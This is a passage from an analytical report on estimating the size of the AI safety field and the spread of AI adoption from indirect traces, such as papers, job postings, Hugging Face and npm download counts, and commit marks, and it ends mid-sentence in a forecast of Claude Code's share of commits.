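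Selection rules can hide junior researchers even after they publish. A reader of *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a 2020 collection of safety papers, pointed out that it included a paper by Dan Hendrycks with co-authors at DeepMind. It left out another paper he had led that year, which had four times as many citations but no DeepMind co-authors.

### Vacancies and applications

Job advertisements show how many people employers want, which can be very different from how many exist. LinkedIn reported that vacancies related to AI safety rose 91% in twelve months, according to InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026). That category includes policy staff as well as technical researchers, and the article's examples of highly paid jobs include child-safety roles at Anthropic and Google. A shortage of candidates can also raise the number of open vacancies, because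 each takes longer to fill.

There is some evidence of such a shortage. The evaluator METR advertised salaries of up to $503,000 in August 2026. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money to grow many times larger but was limited by the supply of people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR had 35 staff at the time, compared with McAleese's guess of 31 a year earlier. But an employer's shortage depends on its hiring standards, and METR may turn away people who could do useful alignment research elsewhere.

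Fellowship applications would show interest sooner than papers do, but one person can apply to several programmes, and an applicant may have no relevant skill yet. Totals would also rise and fall during the year because, as Larkin notes, most programmes open for short periods once or twice a year. Downloads of safety software are an even weaker sign. Automated downloads inflate the counts, and a company may use a tool for testing models without employing anyone who could have built it.

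### Which trace for which question

| Question | Least bad trace | Main reason to distrust it |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Staff at known safety organisations | Misses most university researchers |
| Growth | Safety's share of papers at the same conferences, under one definition | Authors may relabel ordinary work |
| Location | Authors' workplaces on narrowly defined safety papers | Misses unpublished and much Chinese-language work |
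| Seniority | Authors' publication histories and roles | Misses senior staff whose employers don't publish |

Alignment's share of papers is a safer measure of growth than the total number of alignment papers, because AI tools speed up the writing of other papers too. Counting different authors would be better still, because the count wouldn't rise when the same people wrote more. ETO's figures are acceptable for showing where the broad field is located, but only within one edition.

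Seniority is the hardest to measure, but the conference study gives some evidence by counting the papers an organisation led separately from all papers its staff helped write. Google DeepMind led 42 safety papers but had authors on 107, a difference the study attributes to how often company researchers co-author and mentor work led by others. MATS, a fellowship programme for new safety researchers, led the most papers, with 48. Ranking organisations only by the papers they led would therefore favour the places where people train and undercount the experienced researchers who supervise them.

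## Job postings as evidence of AI adoption

Economists use job ads to estimate which firms are adopting AI. Job ads cover many more employers than papers and staff lists, which contain little information about firms that use AI without doing research on it.

### From an ad to a data point

Economists usually get job ads from commercial suppliers such as Lightcast and Revelio Labs. According to Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology*, the company's programs have copied ads from more than 220,000 job boards and employers' websites. The same ad often appears on several sites, so Lightcast treats ads as one posting if their job titles, employers and locations match within a 60-day period. This removes up to 80% of the ads it collects.

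Software then tags each posting with an occupation and an average of 13 skills. It uses the surrounding words to decide, for example, whether "AWS" means Amazon Web Services or the American Welding Society. Lightcast retags its whole archive every month, so when it introduced the skill "Generative AI Agents" in January 2025, it could find the skill in older ads too. Retagging stops a new tag from creating a false jump when it appears, but the same search can give different results in different months.

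The number of postings differs from the number of vacancies. Lightcast may record a single posting if a shop advertises ten identical jobs in one town, but it records six if an employer advertises one job on different sites every day for a year. An ad shows a stated intention to hire, but not whether anyone got the job or what the existing staff do.

*How well do online job postings match national sources*, an OECD paper, compared Lightcast's data with official vacancy figures in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. The match was considerably better by region than by occupation or industry. This is a problem for research on AI because AI use differs so much between occupations and industries.

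### Firms that hire people to bring in AI

Economists were using job ads to study AI before ChatGPT. Acemoglu, Autor, Hazell and Restrepo (2022) used the tasks and skills listed in US ads from 2010 to 2018 to identify workplaces exposed to AI. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) summarise that study as finding that exposed workplaces hired less, but that any effect on whole occupations or industries was too small to detect.

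Hosseini and Lichtinger look for firms that advertise for "integrators", people whose job is to bring generative AI into a firm's work. They started with 198.8 million US ads that 281,111 firms had posted between September 2021 and March 2025. They searched these for keywords such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering" and found 603,152 matches, or 0.30%. They then used a language model to filter the matches, which left 131,845 ads for integrators. The other 78% contained a keyword but were not for integrators, so keyword counts alone can overstate this kind of hiring.

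A firm counts as an adopter once it has posted one integrator ad. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, or 3.7% of the sample. About 30 firms a month became adopters before 2023, compared with 456 in August 2023 alone. Adopters averaged 546 employees and other firms 108, so adopters accounted for 16% of employment. The rule explains part of this size difference, because larger firms post more ads and so have more chances to qualify. Software projects with more commits also have more chances to qualify when one agent mark is enough.

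The researchers checked the list by searching 18.3 million job descriptions that workers had written on LinkedIn. Between early 2021 and late 2024, the share that mentioned generative AI rose by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters and 0.7 points at other firms. This is good evidence that the two groups differ. But newly hired integrators would mention AI on LinkedIn, so the rise doesn't show that use had spread to other staff. The keywords also matched 2.9% of descriptions at adopters in early 2021, well before ChatGPT, and some of those matches must refer to older technology or something else.

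The check misses firms where employees use AI without any integrator, which Hosseini and Lichtinger call "silent" adoption. They expect it to miss adopters more often than it wrongly counts firms as adopters. Missed adopters end up in the comparison group and make the two groups look more alike than they are.

Hosseini and Lichtinger used the list to study junior jobs. Junior employment at adopters fell by about 9% relative to other firms in the six quarters from the start of 2023, while senior employment showed no break in its trend. In *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026) also found that junior ads fell more than senior ones in occupations exposed to AI, but the gap opened in 2021–22 and did not change abruptly when ChatGPT came out. Differences in remote work accounted for the part of the gap that a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute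 to ChatGPT. This doesn't refute Hosseini and Lichtinger, who compared firms instead of occupations and found that junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel until the end of 2022. But it means that even a perfect list of adopters would not be enough to establish how AI affected their hiring.

### Counting mentions, and checking them against earnings calls

*Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026) measures adoption more simply, as the share of a firm's job ads that Lightcast tags as mentioning generative AI. The average firm in the sample posted 194 ads over the period studied, and about 0.1% of them mentioned generative AI, or roughly one ad for every five firms. The share varied widely by occupation, and was 6.1% in ads for technical writers.

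Schubert studied whether firms that took up remote work during the pandemic later adopted AI faster. A plain comparison could mislead because firms that like new technology may do both, so Schubert used differences in the pressure to offer remote work. A firm whose work can be done from home faces more of this pressure if other employers in the same area can offer it too. By this method, a 10-percentage-point rise in a firm's share of remote jobs raised the share of its ads mentioning generative AI by 0.4 points. Between occupations within the same firm, the effect was 0.7 points. Both are very large next to an average of 0.1%.

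To check the evidence from job ads, Schubert had a language model read companies' earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. The model had to separate companies that used AI themselves from those that only sold it or talked about it, and a further step removed claims without evidence in the text. For each industry, Schubert then compared the share of firms classified as adopters from their calls with the share that had posted any ad mentioning generative AI. Across industries, each measure explained 45% of the variation in the other.

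That is fairly good agreement for two such different sources, and it supports using ads to rank industries. It gives much less support for using them to estimate the level of adoption in any industry, as Schubert acknowledges. Some of the agreement could also be due to fashion, if executives and recruiters in the same industries both like to talk about AI.

### Exposure is not adoption

Other researchers ignore whether an ad mentions AI and measure exposure, which is how much of the advertised work AI could do. Exposure doesn't depend on whether the employer uses AI, so an ad for a translator has high exposure even if the employer forbids it.

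*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) measured exposure to AI in 9.37 million US job ads, sampled from more than 188 million that employers posted between January 2021 and June 2025. A language model listed the tasks in each ad, then classified each task by whether current AI tools could greatly reduce the time it takes without lowering quality. Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell during 2023 and then partly recovered.

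Average exposure can fall because employers advertise fewer of the exposed jobs, or because they remove exposed tasks from the jobs they still advertise. An invented labour market with two occupations shows how to separate the two:

| | Share of ads, before | Exposure, before | Share of ads, after | Exposure, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copywriters | 40% | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Nurses | 60% | 20% | 70% | 20% |
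| **All ads** | **100%** | **40%** | **100%** | **32%** |

Exposure would have fallen by 5 points if only the mix of jobs had changed, and by 4 if only the copywriters' tasks had changed. With both changes, it fell by 8 points rather than 9, because the change in tasks affected fewer copywriters. In the real data, from the third quarter of 2023 onward, the mix of jobs accounted for 52% of the decline, changes within jobs for 39.5%, and the interaction between them for the rest.

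Exposure is related to adoption. Schubert sorted firms into ten groups by the exposure of the occupations they were hiring for, and mentions of generative AI increased with each more exposed group. Over time, though, adoption can lower exposure. An agency that uses a chatbot to write first drafts may stop asking copywriters to write them, which makes its job ads less exposed. The fall in exposure during 2023 could therefore reflect a rise in adoption.

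### A quarter of businesses, but far fewer ads

The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by December 2026, 25.0% of establishments said they had, with the share above 60% in computing and publishing. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site Indeed's research group, finds that a much smaller share of job ads mention AI. *Ontario* (Wilson, 2026) reports the group's average for nine advanced economies, including the United States, as 7% of ads in May 2026.

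These two shares have different denominators. If a quarter of firms use AI and each mentions it in 8% of its ads, only 2% of all ads will mention AI if every firm posts the same number. Comparing firms with firms is fairer. Hosseini and Lichtinger's figure is 3.7% by March 2025, while the Census Bureau's figures, as given by Tabarrok (2026) in *AI and Employment*, are 3.7% in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. Hosseini and Lichtinger's sample leaves out firms that hired fewer than 20 people over about four years, and the smallest businesses tend to use AI less, so the ads probably revealed less than half of the adopters that the Census survey would have found in the same firms.

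The survey figure also depends on the wording of the question. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services". It then changed this to "any of its business functions", and Tabarrok notes that the result jumped from about 10% to about 18%. The figure was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), so the later rise to 25.0% is probably real growth. The wording changed again on 19 October, after an executive order. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, found that the Bureau now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI.

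Other surveys give much higher figures. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, weighted firms by number of employees and got 32% instead of 18%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of individuals in which about 41% used generative AI for work. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and 69% of their firms used AI.

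| What the figure counts | Period | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ads for integrators of generative AI | September 2021–March 2025 | 0.066% | Hosseini and Lichtinger |
| US ads with a generative AI keyword | September 2021–March 2025 | 0.30% | Hosseini and Lichtinger |
| US firms that had advertised for an integrator | By March 2025 | 3.7% | Hosseini and Lichtinger |
| Ads with an AI-related term, nine economies | May 2026 | 7% | Wilson |
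| US establishments using AI | December 2026 | 25.0% | Lichtenberg |
| US firms using AI, weighted by employment | November 2025–January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| People in the US using generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| Firms using AI, four countries | Published February 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |

Much of the gap between ads and surveys exists because firms can adopt AI without hiring anyone for it. A small accountancy firm can buy a chatbot subscription for its existing staff and post no ads all year. Surveys also count light use. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of executives used AI regularly, but that average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Few employers would mention such a minor part of a job in an ad.

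### How mentions can fall while use rises

Employers also stop naming skills that they take for granted. An ad for an office job today rarely asks for experience with e-mail, although nearly every office uses it. If no ad mentions AI without a reason, then

share of ads that mention AI = share of jobs that use AI × share of those jobs whose ads name it

Suppose AI spreads through a labour market like this:

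| | Jobs that use AI | Ads for those jobs that name it | All ads that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| Year 2 | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Year 3 | 80% | 5% | 4% |

From the second year to the third, use more than doubles while mentions in job postings fall by more than half. Mentions are a better guide in the first two years, though they still understate the growth. They are most likely to mislead late in a technology's spread, because use can't rise above 100% but employers can almost completely stop naming the technology.

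Australia had not reached that stage by October 2026. Dynamic Business' *What SEEK's new jobs data reveals about which roles AI is taking* reports that ads mentioning AI skills on the job site SEEK had risen 72.6% in a year while all ads had fallen 6.4%, so the AI share of ads rose by about 84%. But the vocabulary is changing quickly. Dynamic Business' *Show your work(flow)* reports that mentions of "generative AI" grew 31.3% in the year to September, while mentions of "agentic AI" nearly tripled and those of Claude rose 274% in a single quarter. Searching only for "generative AI" would have missed most of the growth, much as an old list of marker words misses papers written with newer models.

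### Mentions that are not about the job

Mentions of AI in job ads can rise sharply for reasons that have little to do with the advertised work. Since 1 January 2026, Ontario employers with at least 25 employees have had to disclose in their ads whether they use AI to screen or select applicants. Indeed Hiring Lab found that the share of the province's ads with AI-related terms rose from 9% in October 2025 to 28% in May 2026. An ad for a cashier may now mention AI because the employer uses it to screen applicants. A simple keyword search could also count an ad that says the employer does *not* use AI.

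Wilson reports that mentions rose in all 48 occupations that Indeed tracks, with a median rise of 18 percentage points. Mentions also rose from 4% to 12% in the rest of Canada, partly because large employers copied the disclosure into their ads there. Subtracting this 8-point rise from Ontario's 19-point rise leaves 11 points, but that probably understates the law's effect, since the law caused some of the rise elsewhere. The disclosures are useful evidence about AI in recruitment, but they don't show demand for AI skills.

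Fashion can also raise the number of job ads that name AI tools. *Show your work(flow)* advises employers to name specific AI tools in their ads, citing figures that show more ads now do so. An employer that follows this advice will add to the next set of figures even if it uses AI no more than before.

Employers may also use AI to write job ads. A chatbot drafting an ad for a receptionist might add "comfortable with AI tools" because many recent ads contain such phrases. *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce* (Popa, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) removed standard expressions such as "Equal Opportunity Employer" before counting skills. That works for phrases a researcher already knows, but a skill requirement the chatbot invented looks the same as a real one.

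AI-written ads are a bigger worry for measures of exposure, which depend on the whole list of tasks. If a chatbot describes the same job with different tasks from those a manager would have chosen, measured exposure changes even though the work has not. Some of the 39.5% that Wang and colleagues attribute to changes within jobs could come from this. Researchers could test this by comparing employers that began using AI to write ads with similar employers that didn't, before and after the switch.

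Researchers can create false mentions themselves. Lane (2026), in *Forty-Four Percent Of Job Postings Said Workday And The Word Was Ours*, traced an implausibly common mention of the software company Workday to the project's own data. Combining sources can also create a false trend. Popa and colleagues pooled 157,552 ads from twelve public datasets and one live source, and reported a sharp rise in AI skills after 2021. Several of the datasets contain only AI or data jobs. Suppose 5% of ordinary ads mention AI every year, and a dataset of AI jobs supplies none of the pooled ads in one year and 20% in the next. The share of ads mentioning AI then rises from 5% to 24%, although no employer has changed anything.

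### Ads without hires

Some ads don't lead to a hire. The employer may be collecting CVs for later, may have lost the budget, or may be unable to find anyone suitable. Lightcast itself describes postings as a measure of "recruitment marketing" by employers "purportedly" looking to fill vacancies. Hosseini and Lichtinger excluded the 1% of firms with the most ads per hire, and found that many of them were agencies recruiting for other employers.

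Unfilled ads distort estimates of AI adoption most when they are more common among AI jobs than among others. Suppose employers have 1,000 vacancies, 20 of them (2%) for AI specialists. They fill the ordinary jobs within a month but advertise the specialist jobs for six months. If the dataset removes repeat ads only within a 60-day window, it counts each specialist job three times and shows 60 specialist ads out of 1,040, or 5.8%. A shortage of specialists would produce this result, and so would employers who did not intend to hire any. Matching ads to people who later list the job on LinkedIn would help show how many vacancies were filled, but not why the rest stayed open.

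### What AI companies' vacancies reveal about their plans

A leading AI company's job ads can give clues to its plans. An ad is most informative when it describes work the company isn't already known to do, because the company has presumably decided to pay for that work. For example, InternetUA listed child-safety roles at Anthropic and Google. The listings are good evidence that both companies wanted people to work on child safety, but they don't show whether the companies were planning products for children, responding to pressure from regulators or replacing staff who had left.

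The number of vacancies is harder to interpret. If an AI company advertises fewer engineering jobs, its coding agents may be doing more of the work, or the company may have filled its teams or started recruiting through personal contacts. If it advertises more, it may be expanding or having trouble finding candidates. Vacancies are also very weak evidence of AI capability, which can rise without any new hiring.

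Someone could test how well such vacancies predict a company's plans by saving every ad from several AI companies, writing down what each seems to imply, and checking a year later how many of the predictions came true. Looking only at ads that came before a famous product would make them seem far more reliable than they are, because it leaves out the ads that led to nothing.

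## Model and package downloads

A firm that adopts AI without advertising any AI jobs may still download a model or install a coding agent. Hugging Face, the main public host of open-weight models, publishes a download count for every model on its site. Much of the downloading is automatic, so these counts are a rough guide to diffusion.

### What counts as a download

A large model can consist of dozens of files. To avoid counting each file separately, Hugging Face counts only requests for certain "query files", according to its *Models Download Stats*. By default, the query file is usually config.json, a short file that describes the model. Every request for it counts, whether a program fetches the file or only asks for information about it. A program that checks whether its saved copy of config.json is up to date can therefore add a download without transferring any of the model.

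The rules can overcount or undercount downloads. Hugging Face counts each file in the GGUF format, which people often use to run models on their own computers, so someone who copies a whole collection of GGUF files adds several downloads. On the site's forum, a developer reported that the counter ignored real downloads of a model until the developer added a dummy config.yaml file (*HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*). Hugging Face counts dataset downloads more strictly, treating all files requested from one internet address within five minutes as a single download (*Datasets Download Stats*).

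The standard download count for a model covers the last 30 days, as a reply in *Model download statistics* points out, so it can fall when interest fades. A second count covers the model's whole life and should only rise, but in June 2026 it fell for several popular models. The forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* records a drop from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Hugging Face staff called this a known issue. Estimating daily downloads by subtracting each day's total from the next would have given negative numbers.

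### Too many downloads, and too few

Automated testing is a major source of repeated downloads. Many software teams test their code after every change on a fresh temporary computer, which has no saved copy of the model and so has to download it each time. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose tests automatically download OPT-125M, a small model that few people use.

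Default settings have a similar effect. If a program loads a particular model by default, everyone who leaves the setting alone adds to that model's download count. Hugging Face's own demo once added to download counts too. In *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, the user jodiak noticed 11 downloads of a private model that jodiak had uploaded but never used, and a reply explained that loading a model in the demo raised the counter.

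A company can also download a model once and serve millions of customers from its own copy. If a hobby project's tests download a model 100 times a day, they add 3,000 downloads in 30 days, while a bank that runs a chatbot for a million customers from one saved copy adds only one. Because the ratio of downloads to users varies this much, no standard correction can convert download counts into user counts.

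Repeated downloads raise the counts of small models most. Lambert and Brand (2026) say in *The ATOM Report* that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, because it is cheaper to run and is used more often in automated tests.

### Three filters

Longpre and colleagues tried to remove the automated activity. Some of them work at Hugging Face, which gave them access to its internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day, dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total, and for their main rankings counted only downloads made within a year of the model's creation.

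The daily limit would cut the hobby project's 3,000 downloads to 30 if all its tests appeared to come from one user, which is still 30 times the bank's count. The 200-download minimum removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on the site but only 2.4% of downloads, so it can hardly have affected any country's share.

The one-year limit can change a ranking completely. In this invented example, an old American model gets most of a month's downloads:

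| Model | Maker | Age | Downloads | Counted with one-year filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | American | 6 years | 6 million | 0 |
| B | American | 5 months | 1 million | 1 million |
| C | Chinese | 8 months | 2 million | 2 million |
| D | Chinese | 14 months | 1 million | 0 |
| **American share** | | | **70%** | **33%** |
| **Chinese share** | | | **30%** | **67%** |

If nearly all of Model A's downloads come from forgotten test scripts, the filtered ranking is a better guide to what people are choosing now. But if thousands of companies still run their search engines on Model A, the filter excludes real use. It also excludes Model D, which people may have good reasons to prefer to newer models.

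Real models have the same problem. In Lambert and Brand's ranking of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, dated 23 May 2026, all the top ten were more than a year old. The filter would ignore every new download of those ten models, even though models of this size received about a third of the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked.

The filter can also let old models through, because it uses the date the model's page was created. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, was presumably uploaded again, since it ranks second among models whose pages were created between August 2024 and August 2025, accounting for 2.4% of their downloads.

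A revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* tests other limits on model age. With no limit, old models for tasks such as search and classification remain prominent for years. A six-month limit doesn't change the direction of the main trends, but it makes recent shifts look sharper. Neither test includes models that owners removed from the site before the researchers collected the data.

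### China's narrow lead in 2025

Longpre and colleagues found that Chinese organisations' models received 17.1% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, ahead of American organisations' 15.8%. Over the whole period from 2020, the Chinese share was 6.3% and the American share 27.5%. Both comparisons use the one-year filter, so the filter can't explain the rise in China's share. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 14% of downloads in the recent year.

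The lead of 1.3 percentage points is much less certain than the rise. Individuals with no listed organisation received 33.8% of the recent downloads, and international or online groups received 23.8%, so well over half of the downloads are not assigned to any country. Many of these uploads are copies or adaptations of models from elsewhere. The largest uploader, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of downloads and specialises in converting other developers' models into more convenient formats. If someone downloads its version of a Qwen model, the download counts towards an online group instead of China.

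Crediting the original developer could therefore widen China's lead or reverse it. Longpre and colleagues do this in their charts of change over time, but it requires a record of which model each upload came from. In the revised version, they credit only the first parent when a model lists several.

### A much larger lead in 2026

Lambert and Brand avoid most of the old models by choosing what to count. They track about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT and exclude image generators and models that only process text for search or classification. They don't limit repeated downloads. These are the cumulative totals by the developer's headquarters:

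| Region | March 2025 | Share | March 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 29% | 1,150 million | 56% |
| United States | 177 million | 52% | 723 million | 36% |
| Europe | 65 million | 19% | 163 million | 8% |

China's total passed America's in late July 2025. Although the two studies use very different filters and report headline shares of 17% and 56%, both show the two countries close together that summer. China had 52% of combined Chinese and American downloads in Longpre and colleagues' figures for the year to August 2025. In Lambert and Brand's data, China was 23 million downloads ahead at the start of August.

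China's later lead depends heavily on one family of models. Qwen had 942 million downloads by March 2026, about 82% of the Chinese total. All other Chinese models had roughly 208 million, less than a third of the American total. Automated tests inflate download counts most for small models, where Qwen is strongest. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models received 32.9 million downloads, as many as all the models from six other organisations combined, including OpenAI and Mistral.

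Another reason for caution is that Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from the data up to 10 July 2025 but not from the data they added from August onwards. China took the lead within weeks of that change. Unfiltered spikes would exaggerate every region's later growth, and they could exaggerate China's lead if they were more common for Qwen's small models. However, the difference in spikes would have to be very large to account for a lead of more than 400 million downloads.

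Comparing models of similar size at the same age gives a different picture. Lambert and Brand's Relative Adoption Metric is

RAM = model's downloads *t* days after release ÷ tenth-highest count at that age in its size group

A score above 1 means the model is ahead of the typical tenth-place model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored about 19 after a week and 20 after 180 days, while China's DeepSeek V3.2, in the group of the largest models, stayed below 1. Some large American models can therefore do very well even though China leads in total downloads.

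### Checking downloads against paid use

Lambert and Brand also used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models and measures use in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. Among the ten most-used open models each month, Chinese models' share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Repeated downloads can't have produced that rise. China's share of new adaptations of open models also rose, from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026.

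The agreement is weaker for individual companies. Qwen dominated downloads, but DeepSeek and Xiaomi led on OpenRouter in January 2026, with 31.1% and 27.2% of tokens. Xiaomi's model had come out only the month before and was not downloaded on a comparable scale. Many developers evidently used it through a hosting service, which needs to download a model only once to serve all its customers.

OpenRouter's data is also unrepresentative. Longpre and colleagues decided against using it because it covers a limited range of models and users, and its figures overrepresent models that developers can't easily reach through another service. Together, the sources are good evidence that Chinese open models gained a lot of ground in 2025, but much weaker evidence of how large their lead is or which Chinese company is ahead.

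### Downloads and likes

Hugging Face users can also "like" a model, which automated tests don't do. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared likes with downloads for 66,909 models and found a rank correlation of 0.36. A correlation of 1 would mean that both counts rank the models in the same order, and 0 would mean that the rankings are unrelated. Many models that rank high on one count therefore rank much lower on the other.

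Automation is only one possible reason for the mismatch between downloads and likes. The download figure covered the last 30 days, while the likes covered each model's whole life, so a once-famous model that people have stopped using would have many likes and few downloads. People may also like a model they admire but can't afford to run.

The sample also excludes most models on the site. Wu and colleagues started with nearly 2.7 million models and removed those less than 180 days old, then those smaller than 300 mebibytes (about 315 megabytes), then those with fewer than two likes. The likes requirement cut the list from 967,002 to 66,909. The correlation across all models could be quite different.

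### Faking downloads

Downloads are at least as easy to fake as stars. On 7 May 2026, a malicious copy of an OpenAI model topped Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) judged these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". The downloads averaged nearly four per second, which a simple script could produce by repeatedly requesting config.json. All but ten of the likes came from accounts whose names looked automatically generated, so comparing the downloads with the likes would not have exposed the fraud.

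Besides their test of GitHub stars, Shen and Sood ran an experiment with fake downloads. In June 2023 their script downloaded each of 4,814 randomly chosen Python packages 100 times. The official statistics separate out downloads by known bots, but the script's downloads were counted as human. By the end of the treatment, the median treated package had 83 more downloads than the median package in a comparison group of 19,102. Shen and Sood found no rise in real downloads over the following months, though in both experiments a larger campaign might have had an effect.

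People tend to fake whichever metric earns them a reward. *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (Swierzy et al., 2025) examined packages that ranked highly on teaRank, a score intended to reward maintainers of important software. Most of the top packages had since disappeared from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, or npm had replaced them with a security placeholder. The surviving records showed thousands of other packages that depended on each project but fewer than ten downloads a week. The low downloads revealed the scheme, but its organisers could easily have faked those too, since free tools exist for raising npm counts.

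### Coding agents on npm

Many coding agents run from the command line, and developers can install several of them from npm. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* listed these weekly figures in August 2026:

| Agent | npm downloads | Marked public pull requests | Main way to install |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 10.9 million | 172,000 | npm |
| Claude Code | 8.2 million | 514,000 | Anthropic's own installer |

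Codex has a third more npm downloads than Claude Code, but Claude Code has three times as many marked pull requests. Neither count shows which agent has more users. The npm count understates Claude Code because it leaves out everyone who uses Anthropic's installer. The pull-request count understates Codex because Amplifying can identify work done by Codex's cloud version but not work done on a developer's own computer.

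The npm figures count downloads, not users. One developer may download new versions several times a week, and a company's test system may reinstall an agent hundreds of times a day. Amplifying treats the figures as a minimum for demand, but they can be a minimum only for installations. The number of users could be far smaller.

Agents that developers use mainly inside a code editor are even harder to compare. The npm count for GitHub Copilot covers only its command-line version, which has 1.5 million weekly downloads. That is the same as opencode, an agent that installs mainly through npm. Yet Amplifying found 4.1 million commits and pull requests marked as Copilot's and fewer than 100,000 marked as opencode's.

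### When people change channel

A download count covers only one channel, so it changes when people start getting the same product another way:

growth in the count = growth in all installations × change in the channel's share

Suppose developers install an agent a million times a week, always through npm. The company that makes it then releases its own installer. A year later there are two million installations a week, but only 30% go through npm. The weekly npm count has fallen 40%, to 600,000, while total installations have doubled.

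Downloads from a model's original page can likewise fall even if more people use the model, because users may switch to a repackaged version from lmstudio-community or pay a hosting service to run it for them. Before treating a sudden change in downloads as a change in popularity, a researcher should check whether the developer has changed its installation instructions. A second trace that doesn't depend on the same channel also helps. For a coding agent, marked commits should keep rising if developers have only switched installers.

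### Use without a download

Lambert and Brand note that substantial traffic in open models may go through hosts other than Hugging Face, such as the Chinese site ModelScope, and that cloud companies keep their own copies. Counts that leave out ModelScope probably understate downloads of Chinese models, particularly within China.

Both studies assign a download to the country of the model's developer, so neither shows where the users are. Chinese models could be popular worldwide while Chinese programmers use AI relatively little, as their low share of AI-written Python code on GitHub might suggest.

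Download counts also omit closed models, which is a much larger gap. People use the best-known closed models through websites, apps and paid APIs, without downloading them. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate by Nagle and Yue that closed models account for 80% of AI model use and 95% of revenue. If that is right, Chinese open models would account for only 14% of all use even if they made up 70% of open-model use.

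## What traces have added to forecasts

Traces are available within days, while official statistics can take weeks or months. This makes traces useful for nowcasting, which means estimating a present value before the official figures arrive. A nowcast only requires a trace that moves with its target today, but a forecast, which estimates a future value, also requires an assumption about what happens next. A trace can therefore be good for nowcasting but poor for forecasting.

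### Google Flu Trends

The best-known nowcast from a trace is Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008 to estimate current flu levels in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports the share of doctor visits for flu-like symptoms, but about two weeks late. Google's engineers tested 50 million search terms to find those that best matched 1,152 past data points from the CDC.

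*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) describes how Google's flu estimates went wrong. With so many search terms and so few data points, some terms were bound to match the flu data by chance. The engineers had to remove searches about high-school basketball, whose season coincides with the flu's. The first version then missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which arrived outside the usual season. Google revised the model, but from August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 out of 108 weeks. In the winter of 2012–13, it estimated more than twice as many flu-related doctor visits as the CDC reported.

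Lazer and colleagues suspect that Google's changes to its search engine were partly to blame. In 2011 the company began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "cough". Someone with a cold might then have clicked on a search about flu, which the model would have counted as a sign of flu. News coverage of a bad flu season could also have prompted healthy people to search for flu.

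The searches still contained useful information. Lazer and colleagues compared three ways of estimating the current level of flu:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends alone | 0.486 |
| Older CDC figures and the usual seasonal pattern | 0.311 |
| Both together | 0.232 |

Google's model did worse than a simple projection from old official data, but adding it to that projection cut the error by a quarter. Checking for such an improvement is a good test of any trace, because a trace that follows its target may still add nothing to what people could work out from last month's figures.

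AI traces can rarely be checked against independent figures in this way. Errors in Google Flu Trends came to light within weeks because the CDC kept publishing its own flu data. Nobody publishes the true share of commits that coding agents write, so an estimate based on the marks agents leave in commits could grow less accurate for a year without anyone being able to prove it.

### A forecast of Claude Code's share of commits

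On 5 February 2026, in *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos (2026) estimated that Claude Code authored 4% of public commits on GitHub. They expected it to account for more than 20% of daily commits by the end of the year. Anthropic repeated the 4% estimate and described it as double the share a month earlier, according to Amplifying's *Claude Code*, a profile of the product.

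Growing from 4% to 20% by the end of December would take one doubling every 20 weeks. That was cautious by the standards of the time. One public tracker put Claude Code's share at about 0.7% in the week of 29 September 2025 and 4.5% in the week of 16 March 2026. The two readings are 24 weeks apart, so the doubling time was

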